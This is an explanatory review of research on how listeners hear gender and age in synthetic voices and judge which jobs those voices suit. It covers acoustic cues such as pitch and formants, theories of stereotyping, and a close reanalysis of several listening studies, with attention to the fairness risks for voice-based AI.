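# Which jobs a synthetic voice seems to suit: gender and age stereotypes among listeners, and the fairness risks for voice-based AI

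## What does it mean to judge a synthetic voice suited to a job?

A synthetic voice is computer-generated speech, whether or not it imitates a particular person. Most listeners assign it a gender and a rough age, and some then judge it better suited to one kind of work than to another. These judgements matter more as synthetic voices spread. Synthetic speech began largely as an accessibility aid, but *The Sound of Silencing* (Ross, Markl and colleagues, 2026) describes its move into customer service, training and entertainment, including conversations that people would once have had with another person.

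In a typical test of these judgements, a volunteer in southern Italy hears four to seven seconds of Italian from a computer program with no face or body. The voice introduces itself as Giulia and offers help with daily activities. The volunteer then rates its suitability for healthcare, housework, security and front-office work, each on a scale from 1 (unsuitable) to 5 (very suitable). *Identifying synthetic voices’ qualities for conversational agents* (Cuciniello, Amorese and colleagues, 2022) describes this test, which involved 186 people and four voices. There is nothing about nursing or guarding in the introduction, so the listener has to rely on the sound, the name and what they already believe about people who sound like that.

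### From hearing a voice to acting on it

Several separate steps may be involved when a listener scores a voice 4 for healthcare and 2 for security. The listener has heard a gender or an age in the voice, which researchers call an attribution, and which may differ from what the voice's maker intended. The listener may also hold a stereotype, a general belief about what members of a social group are like or are good at. The score itself is a suitability rating. Later, the listener may act on the judgement, for example by taking the program's advice or choosing that voice for a hospital's telephone line. It is easy to measure one of these steps and draw conclusions about another.

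Any step in this chain can fail, including the attribution of gender. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites research in which people sometimes regarded assistants with female voices as neutral or as something else.

For the 2024 dissertation *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, Goodman had 150 people, about half aged 18 to 30 and the rest 65 or over, take advice about medical symptoms from four programs. The programs gave equivalent advice in voices meant to sound like a younger man, a younger woman, an older man and an older woman. Participants could tell the genders apart, though they identified the ages less reliably. They trusted the younger male voice more than the younger female or the older male one, but the effect of the voice was small, and Goodman found no consistent bias by gender or age. Patients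 do apply gender and age stereotypes to human doctors, so these listeners probably held such stereotypes but made little use of them when judging the programs.

Goodman also asked how likely participants were to follow each recommendation. Their answers are still statements of intention. Trusting a source also differs from relying on it, since a patient may trust a program and still go to the doctor.

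Experimenters can check the links separately. *The effect of service robot occupational gender stereotypes on customers' willingness*, a study of hotel robots, first asked 60 people about their gender stereotypes of the bellman's job. The average answer was 5.58, well towards the male side of a scale with a midpoint of 4. The study also played a recorded greeting to 62 people, of whom 58 heard the intended gender. Without these checks, a finding of no effect is hard to interpret, because the listeners may have held no stereotype or may not have heard the voice as a woman's.

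### How a product gets its voice

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, is a program that people operate by talking and that answers in a synthetic voice. People activate it with a spoken keyword, speech-recognition software interprets their request, and the program looks something up or carries out a task. Most assistants have no body or face, so people's impressions of them come almost entirely from the voice.

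A company can get that voice by hiring an actor. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen*, the company worked for five months with casting directors, talent agencies and industry advisers to choose the five voices it launched in September 2023, each sampled from a professional actor. Siegler, in *'Sky' Speaks!*, quotes a Washington Post report on the casting call, which asked for actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and whose voices were "warm, engaging [and] charismatic". The company had therefore specified an age range and a temperament before recording began.

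A firm can also take a voice from a library. ElevenLabs, a large commercial supplier, offers voices shared by its users, clones of particular people's voices, and voices it builds from licensed recordings. Business software companies pass such voices on to their own customers. Salesforce's *ElevenLabs v3 Conversational Voices* lists a gender and a description for each voice and marks one voice per locale as the default, which a product uses unless somebody changes it. ElevenLabs will withdraw its older default voices on December 31, 2026, after which researchers will be unable to repeat experiments with newly generated speech from those voices.

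The newest way to get a synthetic voice is to describe it in writing and have a model generate one to match. Ross and colleagues did this with the phrase "a voice that sounds", followed by an adjective such as "kind" or "competent". This kind of instruction, called a style prompt, can also name a job instead of a character trait. *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025) tests whether models then lean towards one gender.

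Ross and colleagues object to the labels that libraries attach to voices, such as "professional" or "suitable for customer service". They argue that no acoustic feature makes a voice professional in itself, and that the labelling is circular, because a user who asks for a professional voice will probably get something close to the voices already labelled that way. If they are right, the supplier has judged a voice's suitability long before any listener hears the product.

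### Four theories and their predictions

Listeners might treat a program as if it had a sex and an age, even though they know it has neither. The usual explanation is the theory of computers as social actors. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers. They called this behaviour mindless because people do it even though they know they are dealing with a machine.

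The theory is now in some doubt. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated one of its founding experiments, from 1994. In the original, 20 people evaluated a computer tutor, and the scores were higher when they typed the evaluation into that same computer (5.6) than when they used an identical one in another room (4.5), as though they were being polite to it. Heyselaar tested 132 people and got 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests this is because people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that the effect is missing in adults aged 18 to 29 but still present in those aged about 43 to 51.

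It is debatable how far this carries over to voices. The experiment deliberately left out human touches, so the computer had no voice and never referred to itself as "I". A program that talks gives much stronger social cues, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes a similar argument for chatbots, which are also still new. However, *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a revision of the theory in which people develop separate habits for dealing with machines after long experience with them. A listener who grew up with Alexa might then apply a stereotype of voice assistants instead of a stereotype of women.

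Computers as social actors explains why people might apply human stereotypes to a program, but not what those stereotypes contain. For jobs, their content comes mainly from role congruity, the fit between what people expect of a group and what they expect of a job. *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (Eagly and Karau, 2002) proposed the idea to explain why people see women as less promising leaders than men and think less well of women who do what leaders are supposed to do. *Testing and Extending Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice* (Koenig, 2007) states the principle for any group and any mismatched role, so it can also cover age.

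Manzi (2019), in *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, explains how gender stereotypes affect judgments of who suits a job. People tend to think of men as agentic (assertive, independent) and women as communal (caring, helpful). They also think of jobs as needing one set of traits or the other, partly because of who usually does them. When the traits they associate with a person's gender don't match those they think the job needs, they expect poor performance. Stereotypes can also be prescriptive, setting rules for how men and women ought to behave, and people punish those who break them. In theory, this works the same way for both genders, so listeners should penalize a male voice in a caring job as they do a female voice in a guarding job. Manzi finds plenty of evidence that people penalize women in men's jobs, but mixed evidence that they penalize men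 in women's jobs.

A broader theory places social groups on two dimensions, warmth (kindly intent) and competence (ability). Many groups score high on one and low on the other. In *This Old Stereotype*, Cuddy, Norton and Fiske (2005) report that Americans rated "elderly people" 3.78 out of 5 for warmth and 2.63 for competence, compared with averages of 3.18 and 3.10 across all the groups surveyed. Students in Belgium, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan and South Korea gave much the same pattern of ratings. According to the theory, the pattern comes from social position, because people assume that high-status groups are able and that groups not competing with them mean well. *Prejudices in Cultural Contexts* describes women as also stereotyped as warm but less competent, and men and middle-aged adults as competent but less warm.

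The part about women needs updating, at least for the United States. In *Gender stereotypes have changed*, Eagly, Nater and colleagues combined 16 national opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, covering 30,093 adults. The belief that women and men are equally competent became more common. So did the belief that women are more communal, while the belief that men are more agentic did not change. An American listener who gives a low rating to a female security voice today is therefore more likely to doubt its toughness than its intelligence.

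Similarity-attraction is the simpler idea that people favour those who are like themselves. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, pooled 460 results from 313 investigations and found correlations with liking of .47 for actual similarity and .39 for perceived similarity. In Goodman's experiment, sharing a gender or an age group with the voice did not predict trust, but feeling similar to it did. However, people may feel similar to a voice because they already trust it, rather than the reverse.

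Applied to a female voice in a security job and an older voice in a healthcare job, the theories give these predictions:

| Theory | Female voice, security | Older voice, healthcare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers as social actors | Listeners treat it as they would treat a woman guard | Listeners treat it as they would treat an older health worker |
| Role congruity | Lower ratings than a male voice, if listeners think guarding calls for assertiveness | Higher ratings where the job seems to need patience or experience, lower where it seems to need energy or recent training |
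| Warmth and competence | Seen as kindly, and marked down if the job seems to call for ability more than kindness | Welcome as a companion, doubted as a source of diagnosis |
| Similarity-attraction | Women rate it higher than men do | Older listeners rate it higher than younger ones do |

The healthcare column is less certain, because beliefs about a profession can override beliefs about an age group. Goodman cites a study by Hall and colleagues in which people judged doctors from photographs and rated the younger-looking ones as more attentive to patients and the older-looking ones as more competent, roughly the reverse of the general stereotype. An older voice might therefore do well as a doctor but badly on a hospital's technical helpline, and a questionnaire that offers only "healthcare" would not distinguish the two jobs.

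*The role of valence, dominance, and pitch in perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Shiramizu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 504 people, who judged synthetic voices largely on how pleasant and how dominant they sounded, and heard lower-pitched voices as more dominant. A listener could therefore prefer a deep voice for a security job because it sounds dominant, without thinking about gender. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary pitch among voices that listeners hear as the same gender.

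### Preference, stereotype and unfair outcome

IUPUI's *Alexa, Siri, Cortana* describes research by Karl MacDorman's group in which women and men both said they preferred female synthetic voices, which they described as warmer. On a test of implicit responses, women also preferred female voices, but men showed no preference. The word "warmer" hints at a stereotype, but a general preference for female voices does not show what listeners believe about who should do which job.

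If listeners are judging how well a synthetic voice suits a job, their ranking of voices has to change with the job. If they hear two voices speak the same words with the same audio quality, and rank the female voice higher for reception and the male voice higher for security, overall liking cannot explain the result. The evidence that a gender stereotype is involved is stronger if the researchers also confirm which gender each listener heard, and if the gap is widest among listeners who hold the stereotype most firmly.

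An outcome is unfair only if it disadvantages someone. Manzi defines gender discrimination broadly as unfavourable treatment of a person because of their sex or gender, and notes that other definitions also require the treatment to be unjustified. The difference matters here because firms can offer customer preference as a justification. *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence?* reports that this argument is still used for putting female voices in service roles, although the findings on preferences for synthetic speech are inconsistent.

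On either definition, Giulia's low rating for security work harms nobody by itself, because no one has lost a job. *Gay- and Lesbian-Sounding Auditory Cues Elicit Stereotyping and Discrimination* reports stronger evidence for human voices. In a fictitious hiring process, men whose voices sounded gay were at a clear disadvantage when they applied for a typically masculine, high-status position. A comparable finding for synthetic voices would show that people who use a female-voiced assistant go on to treat women worse, or that users lose out because of the voice a firm chose. For example, a patient might ignore good advice to go to hospital because the voice that gave it seemed too young.

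## How do listeners hear a gender and an age in a synthetic voice?

When a person speaks, the vocal folds in the larynx open and close many times a second. This rate is the fundamental frequency, measured in hertz (cycles per second), and listeners hear it as pitch. Synthetic speech is made without vocal folds, but its sound wave repeats in the same way, and listeners seem to use much the same cues to imagine who is speaking.

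### Pitch, resonance and gender

Men's speaking voices average about 100 to 120 hertz and women's about 200 to 220, according to the phonetics research that Mooshammer and Etzrodt review. Individual voices vary more widely. *Breaking the Binary* (De Cet, Obaid and Torre, 2025) gives ranges of 80 to 165 hertz for masculine voices and 145 to 275 for feminine ones. These ranges overlap from 145 to 165 hertz, and studies of human speakers also find that pitch in that overlap does not clearly indicate gender.

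Even outside that band, pitch alone does not determine which gender listeners hear. The throat and mouth, or vocal tract, act as a tube that strengthens some frequencies, called formants. A longer tract has lower formants, and men's tracts are longer on average. Formants give an impression of a speaker's size, much as a cello sounds like a bigger instrument than a violin even when both play the same note.

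A typical woman's pitch is nearly twice a typical man's, at 210 hertz compared with 110, but women's formants are only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as high as men's. Playing a man's recording at 1.9 times its normal speed therefore gives it a typical woman's pitch but raises the formants far too much, and the result sounds like a cartoon animal. If an engineer raises only the pitch, the result may sound like a man speaking in a high voice. Changing a voice's gender convincingly requires shifting pitch and formants by different factors.

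Bryant and colleagues gave Pepper, a humanoid robot, a voice that they meant to be gender-ambiguous. They generated it with different pitch values but did not adjust the formants. Of 50 participants, 64% judged the robot male and only 30% judged it neither male nor female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt, who describe the experiment, suspect the voice was not really ambiguous. Pepper's body may also have influenced the answers, although participants in an Irish study thought its appearance went better with a female voice.

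Breathiness is a weaker cue. Researchers can measure it by comparing the strength of the first two harmonics, the parts of the sound at one and two times the fundamental frequency. According to De Cet and colleagues, the first harmonic is up to 5 decibels stronger than the second in feminine voices and up to 5 decibels weaker in masculine ones. Intonation, the rise and fall of pitch over a sentence, is another cue, and in English livelier intonation tends to sound more feminine.

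Clear vowels can have the same effect. *The Gendered Language (R)Evolution* describes a study by Weirich and Simpson of heterosexual speakers whose sex at birth was male. Those who rated themselves as more feminine spoke at a higher pitch and with more distinct vowels, and listeners used these cues to judge the speakers' femininity correctly. People therefore hear degrees of femininity among speakers of the same gender.

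These figures are not universal thresholds. Findings about pitch and formants do not transfer easily from one language to another, and the average pitch of German- and English-speaking women has fallen over time.

Most experimenters have not worked at this level of detail. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022), a review of research on humanoid robots, counts 28 studies (78% of the total) that used a voice to give a robot a gender. In most cases the researchers took the default male and female voices from commercial software, and only three of the studies mention which pitch makes a voice sound male or female. Two stock voices can differ in pitch, formants, breathiness and melody at once, so if listeners prefer one, researchers cannot tell which cue was responsible.

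Varying the pitch of a single voice is more informative. For *Designing Robot Identity* (2024), researchers randomly shifted the pitch of each of six adult voices from Polly, Amazon's text-to-speech service, by up to three semitones in either direction. A voice at 210 hertz could end up anywhere from about 177 to 250 hertz, which is still above the ambiguous band, so its pitch changes while its gender stays fairly clear.

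### Why age is harder to hear

With age, people tend to speak more slowly, and their voices often become rougher. Roughness comes partly from jitter, the small differences in length between one cycle of the vocal folds and the next. At 200 hertz each cycle lasts 5 milliseconds, and jitter normally stays below 1% of that, or 0.05 milliseconds. Above that level, the voice can sound rough and unsteady. Older women often have lower voices than younger women because of hormonal changes, while men's voices tend to rise a little late in life.

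All these cues have other causes. Conversational speech ranges from 2 to 11 syllables a second, and a young person may speak slowly to be clear, or sound rough because of a cold. In synthetic speech, speed is often just a setting. A company that slows down its telephone voice so that customers can follow it may also make the voice sound older.

Pitch is especially hard to interpret because it signals both age and gender. A female voice at 170 hertz might suggest an older woman or a young woman with a low voice, and some listeners might hear a slightly lower voice as a man's. A high voice could be a woman's or a child's. Pepper's makers intended the robot to be androgynous, but people in a Japanese study perceived it as a boy, giving it both an age and a gender.

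Age is also harder for listeners to judge than gender. Most listeners choose between two genders, and pitch and formants usually indicate the same one. Age is continuous, so two people can hear the same voice and reasonably disagree by ten years. That may be why Goodman's participants judged age less reliably than gender, even though the voices fell into just two broad age groups.

Researchers sometimes judge which ages suit which work before an experiment begins, when they choose the voices. *Designing Robot Identity* excluded Polly's two American English child voices on the grounds that childlike voices were inappropriate for a robot in professional settings, a decision few people would object to.

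### Listening to an ambiguous voice

Mooshammer and Etzrodt wanted to know what people hear when the acoustic cues to gender are ambiguous. They changed the pitch and formants of a single German voice from Google's text-to-speech software, using Praat, a program for analysing and editing speech. This gave them many variants with the same pronunciation and rhythm. They tested the variants on listeners and used the results to choose one male, one female and one ambiguous voice.

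Each of the 343 participants heard one of the three voices, which introduced itself as a new assistant called Kim, a name that both men and women have in Germany. Kim answered a prepared question with a fact about airplanes, love or penguins, which the researchers chose as a masculine, a feminine and a neutral topic. Participants then rated the voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female), with 3 meaning "neither" or "I cannot judge".

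Listeners had little doubt about the gender of the male and female voices. The average ratings were 1.22 and 4.90, and about 90% of listeners chose the ends of the scale. The ambiguous voice averaged 2.82, close to the middle, but only 20% of its listeners chose the midpoint. Another 46% leaned towards male and 34% towards female, most of them choosing "rather male" or "rather female". The midpoint covered both being unable to decide and hearing no gender, so some of the 20% may have been undecided.

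Other ambiguous voices have had different results. Two producers of Q, an earlier voice designed to be genderless, said that half of 4,500 people rated it as ambiguous and that the rest split evenly between male and female. Results also depend on how the question is asked. When Mullennix and colleagues offered the categories "male", "female" and "other", listeners gave ambiguous human voices a definite gender, whereas listeners using graded scales have shown uncertainty.

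The listener's own identity may also make a difference. De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026), in *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?*, asked 18 nonbinary people to label four synthetic voices, without telling them that the voices came from recordings of nonbinary speakers. Of the 72 labels, 39 included terms other than male and female, such as "nonbinary" and "any gender". Two participants used only male and female labels. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether other listeners would have answered differently.

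A mechanical sound can make it hard to tell whether a voice is meant to be male or female. In a very small experiment by Behrens and colleagues, three of six participants called a male or female robot voice ambiguous when the researchers had deliberately kept it mechanical. Such voices are now old-fashioned. The Max Planck Society's *How attractive do AI voices sound?* (2025) reports that people often mistake synthetic voices for human ones, so they probably assign a gender to today's voices about as readily as to a stranger's voice on the telephone.

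### The topic and the listener's stereotypes

The topic Kim talked about had no significant effect on the gender people heard in the ambiguous voice. The perceived gender depended instead on how masculine or feminine each listener considered the topic. Listeners who called their topic female rated the voice about two points closer to the female end of the scale than those who called it male. Mooshammer and Etzrodt conclude that people use stereotypes about a topic to make sense of an unclear voice.

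Participants rated the topic after hearing the voice, so the gender they heard could also have influenced their rating. For example, someone who thought they had heard a woman talking about airplanes might have found airplanes less masculine as a result. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so comparing the topics is a better test of cause and effect, and that comparison showed no clear effect. However, only 113 people heard the ambiguous voice, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

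Listeners' own gender and their gender stereotypes made no significant difference either. To measure the stereotypes, the researchers asked whether the man or the woman in a couple should do things such as propose marriage or decorate the house. Such questions may not measure beliefs about work well. Age had a small effect, with older participants hearing the voice as more female.

The participants also rated Kim's personality, and their ratings only partly matched the stereotypes. The female voice scored higher than the male voice on expressive traits, which concern warmth and feeling (2.47 against 2.05 out of 5). On instrumental traits, which concern getting things done, the two were almost equal, at 3.25 and 3.21, and the ambiguous voice scored 2.97. All three voices scored higher on instrumental than on expressive traits, perhaps because people expect an assistant to be practical, whatever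 its gender.

### "She" or "it"

The pronouns people use for an assistant are another clue to how they think of it. For *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues collected 39,123 English-language reviews and forum posts written between 2017 and 2021, and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant. A few per cent of these were "they" and "them".

| Assistant | Where people wrote | "She" or "her" | "He" or "him" | "It" |
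| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa | Amazon | 70% | 0% | 27% |
| Alexa | Google Play | 77% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Alexa | Reddit | 75% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Google Assistant | Google Play | 37% | 6% | 55% |
| Google Assistant | Reddit | 11% | 4% | 80% |
| Siri | Reddit | 81% | 6% | 11% |

Alexa and Google Assistant both had female default voices, yet people were far more likely to call Alexa "she". The obvious difference is that Alexa is a common woman's name, while "Google Assistant" is not a person's name. The assistants' replies are a less likely explanation, because two annotators judged 47% of Google Assistant's replies to be humanlike, compared with 22% of Alexa's, and neither assistant's vocabulary leaned noticeably towards one gender. Siri had a female default voice in most languages, including American English, and although users could switch to a male one, people on Reddit still overwhelmingly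 wrote "she".

These figures probably overstate how many people think of Alexa as a woman. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study by Fortunati and colleagues in which 20% of participants explicitly labelled Alexa as neutral or as something other than male, female or neutral. Half used no gendered language when talking about Alexa, and another 15% used neutral wording such as "they". Pronoun counts leave out people who always say "Alexa", and those who say "she" may do so out of habit, as some people do for ships.

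### What names, accents and words add

Designers have long given synthetic voices names and scripts that, like the sound itself, suggest who is speaking. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project on sex and gender in research, describes synthetic voices from a set of recordings published in 1987. One, Huge Harry, told users that he was very large, had a deep voice and could "serve as an authority figure". Another, Whispering Wendy, asked whether people could understand her whispering. If listeners had found Harry authoritative, it would have been unclear whether they were responding to the pitch, the name or the script.

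Many later experiments have a milder form of the same problem. In the Italian test by Cuciniello and colleagues, Giulia had a woman's name as well as a woman's voice, so both might have contributed to a low rating for security work. A neutral name such as Kim removes the influence of the name.

Pictures can also affect which gender listeners hear. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) describes a test of Quinn, a Siri voice that Apple designed to be gender-neutral. Listeners tended to hear Quinn as female, especially when they saw a portrait of a woman at the same time, even though the picture was irrelevant to their task.

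An accent can suggest where a speaker comes from, and sometimes their ethnicity. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study by Holliday of two voices that Apple added to make Siri more diverse. Roughly equal shares of listeners heard these voices as Black and as White, whereas most heard the older Siri voices as White. The newer voices also prompted racial stereotypes. If an experimenter compares a male and a female voice with different accents, listeners may be reacting to the accent.

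What a voice says can affect how masculine or feminine it seems, even when it is clearly male or female. Nass and Brave found that female voices seemed less feminine, and male voices less masculine, when the speech was about products associated with the other gender. Testing listeners who do not know the language can help separate the effect of sound from that of meaning. In research from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2026), people who knew no German rated synthetic German voices as more humanlike than native speakers did, and the content of the speech did not affect their ratings. Lozo (2025), in *Invitation to a Short Study on Artificial Voices*, also welcomed people who knew no German to a listening test of German-speaking voice assistants.

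Even children associate certain jobs with certain voices. When Cartei and colleagues asked children to imitate people in different jobs, the children used higher voices for a nurse or a beautician than for a builder or a mechanic. They changed their formants as well as their pitch, although nobody had asked them to talk about the job or to sound like a man or a woman.

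## Which jobs do listeners think suit which synthetic voices?

Adults may associate jobs with voices much as those children did. The simplest way to find out is to play them synthetic voices and ask what work each would suit, as Cuciniello and colleagues did in the Italian test with Giulia. The same people rated the same four voices for four kinds of work, so the results give some idea of whether the voices' ranking changes with the job.

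### Four voices and four jobs

The 186 listeners came from Campania, the region around Naples. They were split into four age groups of 45 to 49 people: adolescents (average age 15), young adults (28), middle-aged adults (49) and seniors (75). Everyone heard all four voices in random order and filled in a questionnaire after each one.

Acapela Group, a Belgian speech company, made the high-quality voices, Giulia and Antonio, for a European project to build a virtual coach for older people. The researchers made the low-quality voices, Clara and Edoardo, with the text-to-speech program Natural Reader. Acapela's experts helped rate the quality of the voices, which is a slight conflict of interest, but the listeners clearly agreed with their ratings. All four voices spoke Giulia's sentence, each using its own name in place of hers.

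These are the average suitability ratings from the whole sample, out of 5:

| Job | Giulia (female, high quality) | Antonio (male, high quality) | Clara (female, low quality) | Edoardo (male, low quality) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 3.78 | 3.58 | 3.33 | 3.24 |
| Housework | 3.52 | 3.33 | 3.31 | 3.07 |
| Security | not reported | 3.44 | 3.12 | 3.11 |
| Front office | 3.43 | 3.32 | 2.92 | 2.93 |

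Voice quality generally made more difference than gender. On average, the two good voices scored 0.39 points higher than the two poor ones for healthcare and 0.45 higher for front-office work, while the female voices scored only 0.15 and 0.05 higher than the male ones. For housework, the gaps were about the same, at 0.24 for quality and 0.22 for gender.

The researchers report no significant difference between Giulia and Antonio for either healthcare or front-office work. Gender may still have made a difference in healthcare, because Giulia led Antonio there by 0.21 points, only slightly less than Antonio's significant lead of 0.25 over Clara.

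### Where gender made a difference

In Cuciniello and colleagues' study, Antonio scored significantly higher for security work than the two poor voices across the whole sample, but the researchers report no significant lead over Giulia. Their tests therefore support a narrower claim than their abstract, which says that listeners judged Antonio significantly more qualified for security work. The researchers don't give Giulia's overall average for security, but the averages for separate age groups suggest that it was about 3.3, a little below Antonio's.

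Young adults did distinguish between the two good voices. For security, they gave Antonio 3.66 and Giulia 3.16, hardly more than the lower-quality Clara (3.13). The gap between Antonio and Giulia looks like a stereotype of guarding as men's work, but a simple preference for male voices should also have put Edoardo ahead of Clara, and those two scored almost exactly the same across the sample. Perhaps the young adults liked something about Antonio in particular, such as a dominant tone.

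The evidence for a gender stereotype is stronger for housework. Middle-aged listeners rated Giulia 3.29 and Antonio 2.81, and the whole sample rated Clara significantly higher than Edoardo. Edoardo's last place fits a stereotype of housework as women's work, although the researchers call it surprising. The female voice was rated higher in both pairs, so the pattern doesn't depend on one unusual speaker.

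Some of these differences could still be due to chance. There were 32 possible comparisons between a male and a female voice within an age group (four jobs, four age groups and two pairs of voices matched for quality). Only two were significant, those for security among young adults (p = .033) and housework among the middle-aged (p = .014). A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if no real difference existed. The researchers corrected for multiple tests, but they analysed each job separately, so the correction probably did not cover all 32 comparisons.

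Analysing the jobs separately also left out the most useful test, whether the gap between male and female voices changes from one job to another. It may change among young adults, whose average ratings were higher for Giulia in healthcare (3.61 against 3.31) and for Antonio in security. The published tests don't show whether that reversal is larger than chance would produce.

### How large were the effects?

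A significant result may still be small. Cuciniello and colleagues report F values, from which a reader can work out a common measure of effect size called partial eta squared. It is the variation that a factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the leftover variation, or error. An F value is based on the same two quantities, but it first divides each by its degrees of freedom, df1 for the factor and df2 for the error. Rearranging gives:

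partial eta squared = (F × df1) / (F × df1 + df2)

In the healthcare ratings, the F value for the difference between voices was 14.075, with 3 and 534 degrees of freedom. The top of the fraction is therefore 42.2 and the bottom 576.2, which gives 0.07. For the listener's age group, F was 30.994 with 3 and 178 degrees of freedom, so the sum is 93.0 divided by 271.0, or 0.34. The same calculation for all four jobs gives:

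| Job | Voice | Listener's age group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Housework | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Security | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Front office | 0.07 | less than 0.01 |

The figures in the two columns are shares of different totals because they use different error terms, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that the listener's age mattered about five times as much as the voice in healthcare. Suppose one listener gives every voice a 5 and another of the same age gives every voice a 2. That disagreement adds to the error in the comparison of age groups, because it makes people of the same age look less alike. It adds nothing to the error in the comparison of voices, because each listener's ratings are compared with their own other ratings, and the error is how much listeners disagree about how far apart the voices are.

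Comparing points on the rating scale is fairer. For healthcare, the highest-rated and lowest-rated voices were 0.54 points apart, while the age groups that gave the highest and lowest ratings (seniors, at 4.39, and the middle-aged, at 2.96) were 1.43 points apart. For security, the gaps were about 0.3 and 0.9. Listeners' age therefore made more difference than the voice, but by a factor closer to three than to five.

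The figures in the voice column are small, but they still overstate the effect of gender because the four voices also differed in quality. The researchers could have separated gender from quality by treating them as distinct factors, but they analysed the voices as four unrelated items.

### What else could explain the ratings

The study used only one voice for each combination of gender and quality, so Giulia and Antonio may have differed in many ways besides gender. Recruiting more listeners would make the comparison between these two voices more precise, but the researchers would have needed several voices of each gender to learn more about female and male voices in general.

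The comparison of good and poor voices has a similar problem, because both good voices came from one company's software and both poor ones from another's. A difference between the pairs might therefore reflect accent, rhythm or recording level as well as quality. The gendered names are a further complication, and the name Antonio may have reminded some listeners of a particular person.

The sentence itself probably favoured some jobs, since an offer of help with daily activities fits a carer or home help better than a guard or receptionist. This may partly explain why Giulia and Antonio both got their best ratings for healthcare.

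Seniors gave the voices nearly uniform scores. Their healthcare ratings ranged only from 4.33 for Edoardo to 4.44 for Giulia, whereas middle-aged listeners gave the same two voices 2.49 and 3.52. Because seniors made up about a quarter of the sample, their scores pulled the overall averages together and made differences between the voices harder to detect. The researchers suggest that seniors had less experience with technology and were less able to hear differences in quality.

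For front-office work, though, the seniors' ratings were no higher than anyone else's, so they weren't simply choosing high numbers. They gave Giulia 3.03, significantly less than the 3.76 from middle-aged listeners. They may have welcomed a talking helper at home but seen little use for one at a reception desk. That would be a judgement about the job and the technology, and would have little to do with who the voice sounded like.

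Men and women gave similar ratings overall for all four jobs. The one notable exception was housework among seniors, where men gave the voices an average of 4.51 and women 3.53. The researchers report no sign of similarity-attraction, which would lead women to favour the female voices and men the male ones.

### The ages listeners preferred

The questionnaire also asked about the age of the voice. Each person answered once for every voice, so these percentages are shares of answers and not of people:

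| Listeners | 19–28 | 29–38 | 39–48 | 49–58 | 59 or over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adolescents | 53% | 36% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Young adults | 23% | 56% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Middle-aged | 9% | 36% | 47% | 8% | 0% |
| Seniors | 7% | 28% | 20% | 20% | 26% |

Cuciniello and colleagues present these answers as preferences. Read that way, most people wanted a voice fairly close to their own age. Seniors were the exception, as more than half of their answers were for a voice under 49. Senior men preferred older voices than senior women did.

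It is not certain which of two questions produced the figures, the one asking what age listeners would prefer or the one asking what age the voice sounded. In their methods section, the researchers say the first item asked about preference, but in their appendix they say the third did, and they report only one set of answers. If those answers were about how old the voices sounded, the table would show that older people heard the same voices as older, which is also believable.

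Without the other set, we can't tell whether Antonio sounded older than Giulia, and a difference in apparent age might explain some of the job ratings. Nobody asked listeners which age would suit which job, so the table doesn't show whether an older voice suits healthcare better than security.

### Changing one feature of the voice

A more recent experiment avoids several of these problems by changing a single acoustic feature. In *The Influence of Voice Masculinity and Femininity on Adults' Expectations*, Garnham, Canessa-Pollard and colleagues (2026) used recordings of eight real children, four boys and four girls aged eight or nine, all asking "Where were you a year ago?" The researchers used Praat to make three versions of each recording. They moved the formants closer together, which makes a voice sound deeper and more masculine, or further apart, which makes it sound more feminine.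 They did not change the pitch, which was almost the same for every child.

The listeners were 50 teachers and 49 parents who didn't know the children. They knew whether they were hearing boys or girls, and rated how good each child would be at six jobs, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Builder, mechanic and lorry driver were the masculine jobs, and babysitter, nursery teacher and beautician the feminine ones.

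| Children and jobs | More masculine version | Average version | More feminine version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boys, masculine jobs | 3.33 | 3.22 | 2.77 |
| Boys, feminine jobs | 2.92 | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| Girls, masculine jobs | 3.28 | 3.09 | 2.88 |
| Girls, feminine jobs | 3.04 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Here the ranking of the voices does reverse with the job, and the reversal was highly significant for both boys and girls. The deeper version did worse in the feminine jobs, so listeners can't simply have preferred one version or taken a deeper voice as a sign of an older and more capable child. The statistical model also allowed for differences between individual children and between jobs, which makes it less likely that one unusual voice produced the result.

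Most of the effect came from listeners marking down voices that clashed with the job. Boys with feminine-sounding voices lost nearly half a point in the masculine jobs, but scored no better than boys with average voices in the feminine jobs. Girls with masculine-sounding voices were an exception, gaining about 0.2 points in the masculine jobs. Garnham and colleagues cite Devers and Meeks, who similarly found that a masculine voice makes a woman seem more competent in traditionally male work.

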